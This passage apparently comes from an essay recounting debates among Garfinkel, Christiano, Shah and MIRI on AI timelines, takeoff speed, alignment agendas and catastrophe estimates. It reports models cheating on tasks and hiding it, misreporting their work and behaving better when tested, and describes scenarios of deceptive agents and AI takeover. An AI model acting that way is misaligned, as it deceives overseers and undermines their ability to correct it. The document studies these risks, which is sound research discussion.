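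He didn't think new evidence could explain all of this. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. Dai had already objected to a slide that seemed to imply nobody had noticed the flaws until recently, and Garfinkel agreed that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, among others, had written good critiques long before. So people had been wrong either to worry as much as they once did or to worry less now. They might have set roughly the right priorities anyway. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, he had pointed out that only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to risks from AI, which is hardly excessive if the risk is at least modest.

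Daniel remembered it differently. By the summer of 2017, he wrote, staff at key organisations were already saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model, and most people he knew who had a considered view in 2017 had kept that view. One influential researcher with extremely short timelines had since shortened them further. Daniel thought the mix of people had changed instead, as younger researchers with a background in machine learning arrived and sided with Christiano over MIRI. He named Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel as examples.

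Shah replied that his experience matched Garfinkel's better, and that the explanation was wrong about its examples. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed systems, Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science, and Garfinkel was in international relations. Shah suspected that they had all chosen machine learning approaches because they disagreed with MIRI and thought those approaches would do more good. Daniel accepted this and corrected his comment, though he still thought that more people with machine learning backgrounds were entering the field. The correction matters because attributing people's views to their training makes it easy to avoid engaging with their reasons.

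The thread offers only a few people's conflicting memories of whether individuals had changed their minds. Garfinkel and Daniel did agree that people had deferred to each other too much. Daniel recalled a period when people around him were agitated because "people at OpenAI had short timelines", without knowing which people or how short.

### Deception since 2020

Garfinkel expected people to see failed or harmless deception before the dangerous kind. This is one of the few claims in the thread that can be checked against later events, and so far it has held up. By 2026, developers and outside testers had reported many cases of models cheating on tasks and concealing it, giving false accounts of what they had done, or behaving better when they could tell they were being tested. Many of these cases came from experiments designed to provoke them, and none led to a catastrophe.

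But his argument also depended on people using the early signs to fix the problem before systems became capable of serious harm, and nobody has found a fix that works reliably. Models that recognise tests are especially difficult because they make trial and error less informative. The record also leaves out any deception that nobody caught. And someone who expected a treacherous system to wait before acting could still have expected clumsier systems to fail first, so the evidence that progress is gradual is stronger than the evidence that it will end well.

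In 2023 Garfinkel said on the Hear This Idea podcast that if developers consistently penalise violence in training, they may well get systems that don't want to be violent, and that people had dismissed this possibility too quickly. He compared this with human evolution. Killing a neighbour usually went badly for our ancestors, and most people now are averse to killing, even to killing chimpanzees. But some people lack this aversion, and others care about digital minds in distant galaxies, which nobody would have predicted from the pressures of natural selection. He concluded that training might also produce strange goals, and that it would be wrong to be very calm about it.

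Garfinkel's slides for *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk from around the same period or later, show how people might miss the warning signs. In a scenario set in 2035, a company tests an AI agent much more advanced than anything released before. The gap is so large partly because caution has led companies to hold their systems back. The company believes it has removed the agent's dangerous capabilities. Vast numbers of copies run with full internet access and keep learning. Some turn out to be deceptive, and by the time anybody grasps the extent of the problem, the harm is very difficult to stop. The public sees a sudden jump even though the research was gradual, and the many years of small public failures that Garfinkel counted on in 2020 partly disappear.

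### What became of FHI and of the estimate

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had already left the university to become an independent organisation. Garfinkel is now its executive director. GovAI said in its report on 2025 that it planned a larger presence in Washington.

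He has also raised his estimate. In 2021 he reviewed a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, which divided the case for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. Garfinkel's probabilities came to 0.4%. He said in a comment under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that this surprised him, because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent, and that splitting the argument into so many steps might have lowered the result.

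By May 2023 his estimate for the century had risen to a low to mid single-digit percentage, at least several times his 2020 range. He stressed that nobody had a clear method for making such an estimate, and that his was still below average for the field, where 20% was not at all unusual. He still thought closer study would probably make people less worried about AI, but gave perhaps a one-in-ten chance that it would show the arguments to be very strong.

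## Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, 2021–2022

Nine months after Garfinkel's thread, Christiano took about 80 questions on LessWrong. Like Garfinkel, he thought progress would probably be gradual, but he was less sure that this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Shah was more optimistic than most alignment researchers, and in March 2022 he argued for his view with people on MIRI's side.

### Leaving OpenAI

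Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then joined OpenAI, according to AXRP. He told LessWrong readers that he left mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He would probably have moved sooner if he hadn't ended up managing the alignment team after Geoffrey Irving left. Several other people left at about the same time, including many of those he used to talk to. He said this was "definitely not a complete coincidence", but he didn't want to speak for them.

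He still thought OpenAI was a good place for people who wanted to apply safety methods to the newest models, although he was a few months out of touch. He also suggested DeepMind and Google, and ARC for anyone who suited its theoretical work.

At ARC, Christiano wanted to find an algorithm that worked well in practice, could be adopted by AI companies immediately, and would leave them much better placed for later alignment problems. He planned to publish it, help companies use it, and advise people who were pressing companies to take alignment seriously. He hoped to hire perhaps two researchers in 2021 and, if things went well, to double the staff every year or two for a while.

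Christiano gave about even odds that someone could develop an algorithm that looks, on paper, as if it should align powerful machine learning systems. He said this was probably his biggest disagreement with the people around him, who mostly doubted it but were happy for him to try. Even if he was right, the algorithm might still fail when built.

Christiano wasn't sure whether ARC would stick to theory. It later also began testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, and that part of ARC became the independent evaluator METR. Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

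### What developers would use in an emergency

One reader asked which safety research had reduced the risk from AI. In reply, Christiano imagined that the companies training the largest models suddenly had enough computing power to make dangerous ones. He thought they would want to use something like reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs they rate highly. In his view, it would help that people at those companies already knew the method.

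The hard part is rating work that people can't easily judge, and two proposals use AI systems to help. In debate, two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from many copies of a model, and the next model learns to produce those answers by itself. Christiano thought existing discussion of both would help moderately in his imagined emergency. He also saw a "modest chance" that interpretability research would expose a serious problem in a trained model and persuade its developers to change course.

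Joe Collman, a commenter, doubted that the people in an amplification scheme would stick to their task. He suggested that an altruistic person with vast computing power might think of something more valuable to tell the world than the answer to their assigned question. A model that learned from such people might also learn to ignore questions, or to deceive its users for their own good. Christiano replied that he was picturing an organisation rather than one isolated person. It would have contractors, managers and a lot of discussion of difficult cases, and nobody would make many value judgements alone. Collman found this helpful but still felt there was a significant problem that he couldn't yet state precisely.

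Christiano saw less value in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what people want from how they behave. He thought developers might as well ask people "Is this good?" and help them give better answers. Another reader asked how many more ideas of about that size researchers needed before they could reliably build human-level AI that wouldn't cause something as bad as extinction. Christiano's median estimate was between 10 and 20, but he gave significant probability both to none and to very many.

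### The mathematical agendas

A reader asked about three more mathematical lines of research. Christiano saw value in all of them but preferred work he could apply more directly. He warned that his thoughts in this answer were "half-baked."

He was most positive about Vanessa Kosoy's agenda, which uses learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from data, to study alignment. He liked that its problems were well posed and that people could prove theorems about them. He didn't expect to use the resulting algorithms, partly because they need an adequate reward function and he saw no way to get one without first solving much of the rest of alignment. But he thought researchers might learn something useful along the way. He rated such work as less valuable than work he saw as directly applicable, "though not by a huge factor".

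MIRI's work on the foundations of agency came second. Christiano sometimes used its ideas as examples in his own thinking, especially logical inductors, a theoretical model of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He would have preferred researchers to work more directly on the main problem and do other things when they came up.

His third choice was research on causal incentives, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what a system has a reason to influence. Christiano objected that most of the systems people want to deploy will have some troubling incentives, so the method can't be used to filter out the dangerous ones. Ryan Carey, who worked on the research, agreed that nobody could remove all such incentives. His more modest goal was for the researchers to prove, for a particular thing such as a shutdown button, either how to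 remove the incentive to control it or that this was impossible under realistic assumptions.

### Timelines and takeoff

Christiano's median date for transformative AI was 2065, and he gave perhaps a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2040. He meant AI that makes the world economy double every four years, or grow about 19% a year. He added that his answer probably didn't match one he had given earlier in the thread, and that he had left the inconsistency in to show readers how unstable his estimates were.

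Another of his answers does seem to imply an earlier date. He guessed that hardware and software together had to improve by about ten orders of magnitude to reach human-level AI, with about half of that coming from each. He gave better than even odds that inventions like those behind recent neural networks only make training more efficient, in which case human-level AI needs no particular new idea. He noticed that this might imply much shorter timelines than he usually gave, and attributed most of the difference to having answered quickly.

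Kokotajlo asked about an even larger increase. Suppose that all hardware became a trillion times faster, an improvement of 12 orders of magnitude. Christiano gave a 70% chance of transformative AI within five years. He was about 90% confident that it would be possible with that much computing power, and 80% confident that, if so, researchers could adapt their methods in time:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Kokotajlo replied that the second factor shouldn't count, because the question was how much computing power today's ideas would need. On that reading, Christiano's answer was nearly 90%. Cotra's forecast started from the same question. Her median was 12 orders of magnitude, so she gave about a 50% chance that this would be enough. If Christiano believed 90%, he should have expected a smaller increase to suffice than Cotra did. Kokotajlo's own figure was 80%. He reported that Cotra found that plausible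 but was trying to adjust downwards for biases and for things she hadn't thought of.

AI has improved fast enough since 2021 that Christiano's quick calculation looks more accurate than his considered median. But his 2065 date was for an economic change, and the world economy still grows by only a few per cent a year. AI might be able to do most intellectual work some time before it makes the economy grow at 19% a year.

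Kokotajlo thought that humans would probably lose control of the future to AI before economic growth visibly sped up. Christiano disagreed and gave several more estimates in reply, but called all of these numbers unreliable and made up on the spot.

| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| World output starts a one-year doubling before it has finished a four-year doubling (his definition of fast takeoff) | about 25% |
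| AI lets a small group take over the world before it can meaningfully speed up the world economy | about 10% |
| Many people gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction before growth speeds up | about 5% |
| At some point, many small groups could each destroy the world if nobody regulated the technology | about 50% |
| At some point before growth speeds up, AI makes influential people's beliefs less accurate on balance | about 50% |
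| Developers keep AI so much to themselves that it doesn't meaningfully speed up growth | about 5% |

Christiano's definition of fast takeoff includes takeoffs that last for years, which are much slower than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. This helps explain why he gave fast takeoff a 25% chance, which is high for someone who mostly sided with Robin Hanson in Hanson's old debate with Yudkowsky on the subject. Christiano thought earlier technological change was mostly a good guide to AI and that Yudkowsky's arguments for treating AI differently were weak. He also called the justification for Hanson's timelines "almost comically flimsy".

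### A catastrophe that everyone can see

Christiano didn't give an overall probability of catastrophe in the thread, but he did say how he thought it would happen. When a reader asked him to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct, Christiano guessed that developers hadn't been following the best available practices. In this scenario, their systems made poor long-range predictions, which didn't reflect how likely society was to collapse. Things went increasingly wrong while everyone yelled about it, with no dramatic moment when the machines seized control. Critics could explain many of the problems quite well, and institutions fixed the obvious ones, but the remaining problems were "not quite obvious enough" for institutions to handle intelligently.

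This directly challenges Garfinkel's expectation that gradual progress would give people time to notice problems and fix them. In Christiano's story, people do notice. The COVID-19 pandemic had made Christiano take such stories more seriously. He had thought there was a moderate chance that societies would be unusually competent when a problem was costing them enormous sums and had everyone's attention. Their response to the pandemic was about as good as usual, so he raised his overall probability of doom, though he hadn't worked out by how much.

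In April 2023, Christiano put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22%, according to the summary on Longterm Wiki. He distinguished this from the probability of extinction.

Christiano had given some reasons for that distinction in March 2022, in the group session that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. A reader asked what happens when an alignment method works on weaker systems but fails on stronger ones. He thought the method would usually work until the system could outwit or overpower its overseers, after which training would no longer constrain it much. He was sceptical of near misses, in which the system learns most of what humans value but makes a slightly wrong utopia. But he gave about a 50% chance that such systems would leave humans a tiny share of the universe, perhaps one part in 10³⁰, because they cared about humans a little or as part of a trade with other civilisations.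 He gave a less than 50% chance that the outcome would be acceptable for reasons of cosmic fairness and cooperation, and said this depended partly on very hard questions in moral philosophy.

### Shah's 90%

Shah had given his own estimate to AI Impacts in August 2019. He saw a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, even with no additional effort from the longtermists of the time (people who prioritize the long-run future). This was his view before he took other researchers' opinions into account. He first said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90% while complaining that it sounded far too confident.

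His most important reason was that progress would be gradual. AI systems would fail in smaller ways before they could fail in ways that killed everyone, and researchers would fix the underlying faults rather than patch over them. He pointed to the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems treat some groups unfairly. He also expected developers to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

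Shah also expected more capable systems to be easier to understand. A narrow image classifier can work with strange features that no human would use, such as a detector for "lemon tennis balls" in one of its late layers. A system trained on a much wider range of tasks would need concepts that are useful everywhere, such as objects, causes, wanting and deceiving, and researchers could look for those inside it. He called this mostly an intuition. He agreed with one of the interviewers that people could understand a system and still do terrible things with it.

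His last reason was that AI systems probably wouldn't consist of a goal plus a general intelligence that pursues it. He expected a jumble of learned habits that push in roughly one direction, as in humans, who can change their goals fairly often. He acknowledged that this weakened the classic arguments for danger more than it showed that AI would be safe. He also thought AGI would probably come from mesa-optimisation, which is a standard reason for worry. He gave these estimates:

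- About 50% that AGI would arrive within two decades.
- About 30–40% that it would arrive within two decades and come from roughly current techniques.
- About 70% that it would be a mesa-optimiser, if it did come that way.

When the interviewers asked about computing power, he realised he had no good reason to think there would be enough, and said perhaps he should lower these a bit.

Shah's 90% depends heavily on gradual progress. If AI went from below human level to 10,000 times human level in a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or more, though he said he trusted that number even less than his others. Together, the two figures imply that he gave such a jump at most about a one-in-seven chance (0.1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.14).

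Shah's estimate also covers only the risk from AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests. During the interview, he remembered more than once that people might slowly hand the economy over to AI systems, without any deception, until humans had little say in it. He thought this was still entirely possible, and it is fairly close to what Christiano later described as the most likely route to extinction, so Shah's 90% and Christiano's 22% are estimates of different things.

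### Can you imagine a number that is both even and odd?

Shah had published a long debate with Yudkowsky just before the group session. The commenter Vaniver asked why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one coherent picture of the world, his "mainline", while other people often seemed to say things that were merely not absurd.

In "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations", Shah replied that he did have a complete picture, but it was a probability distribution over many futures. When he said that something might happen, he meant that it happened in a non-trivial share of them. He didn't see why anyone should pick a single future and reason from that, especially about something as uncertain as AI.

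Soares answered that this missed the complaint. People can't imagine many whole futures at once, so they think about properties a future might have, and they can lose track of which properties are incompatible. Someone who claims to be imagining a number that is both even and odd has to produce one such number, and can't prove the claim by pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd. Soares thought almost nobody did the equivalent for hopeful stories about AGI, and asked Shah to describe at least one to Yudkowsky in full detail.

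Shah accepted that complete examples were useful and said he had given fairly concrete ones whenever Yudkowsky asked. What he disputed was Vaniver's further claim that people who reason from separate properties will systematically be too optimistic. They argued about it with arithmetic. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd. If you treat the two properties as independent, you get

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

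so a quarter of numbers should be both, when in fact none are. That is Vaniver's error, and it makes a solution look possible when it isn't. But Shah pointed out that the same shortcut can fail the other way. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so you would expect

0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

of them to be both. The true share is 0.25, because every number divisible by 4 is even. The shortcut is too optimistic when the properties conflict and too pessimistic when they go together.

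Vaniver's real-world example was meat grown from cells in large tanks called bioreactors. According to an analysis Vaniver had read, some of the expected improvements required bigger bioreactors and others required smaller ones, so the forecasts combined gains that couldn't be achieved together. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota. A fairly ordinary learning algorithm was enough, although people had thought the system would need separate solutions for long-term planning, teamwork, hidden information and much else, and that getting all of these at once was very unlikely.

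Shah was right about the arithmetic, but Vaniver had a better point about searching. If you look through many proposals for one that seems to work, you may well pick one whose flaws you have missed. Shah agreed that repeating an estimate in this way causes systematic errors. Suppose ten alignment schemes all depend on the same fact about the world, which has a 10% chance of being true. If you treat the schemes as independent, you get about a 65% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The real chance is at most 10%. Shah said he didn't reason like this, and Vaniver didn't show that he did.

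So the disagreement is about whether the things people want from a powerful AI system are more like the skills needed for Dota or the sizes of a bioreactor. MIRI thought there was a strong tension between making a system capable enough to matter and making it safe to use, but neither example shows whether that is true.

### Does someone need to flip the board?

MIRI's plan for avoiding catastrophe depended on a "pivotal act", a drastic step that ends the period of danger, such as using the first AGI to stop anyone else from building one. In Shah's less dramatic plan, researchers would find a way to align AI systems that added little to the cost of building them, nearly everyone would use it, and regulators would catch the few who didn't.

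Shah expected Yudkowsky to accept that this would count as a pivotal act but to say that nobody would find such a cheap method in time, so he preferred to argue about the method. He thought some of Yudkowsky's followers were wrong to reject the plan simply because it contained no single dramatic step. Another commenter suggested that the two sides also disagreed about whether one misaligned system from a secret military laboratory could defeat any number of aligned ones. Shah agreed that this mattered, but thought it mattered less than whether alignment was extremely difficult.

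Shah thought the risk depended mainly on whether developers' oversight was strong enough for a system to do what its human overseers intended. He treated how strong it needed to be as an unknown fact about the world. He was less worried about institutions than Christiano was. He expected government regulation to reduce the risk, because companies mostly have to trade speed against safety and even badly chosen rules would be unlikely to speed them up. If he also counted governments racing each other to build military AGI, he leaned towards thinking that governments would make things worse, but he said this view was very unstable.

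### Who could help

In 2021, Christiano advised new researchers to learn machine learning reasonably well, get some research experience in any relevant field, and read basically everything about alignment, since there wasn't much. He had found it worthwhile to spend three to six months studying machine learning on his own. He also recommended making one small piece of progress alone, for example by replicating a paper and adding something to it, because this helps people find mentors. He thought most people should then join a team fairly soon.

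By the group session, readers wanted to know who was good enough to do the research. Christiano guessed that the short-term bar for the theoretical work he cared most about was roughly as high as for a tenure-track job at a top university. He blamed this on a shortage of mentors and on researchers' poor understanding of what they should be trying to do. He expected many more people to be able to contribute later.

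Shah set the bar much lower. He thought that most people who could get into a machine learning doctorate at any university would be worth funding, as would a similar number of others, such as strong programmers, if they were all motivated, worked full-time and had a good mentor. He agreed that there weren't enough mentors. He and Christiano differed partly because Shah was thinking of people who develop their mentors' existing ideas, and Christiano of people who could help work out what the ideas should be.

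Someone just starting a doctorate in computer science asked Yudkowsky a similar question, about the most plausible ways to make a difference. Yudkowsky had no advice, and said it wasn't clear to him what made a difference any more.
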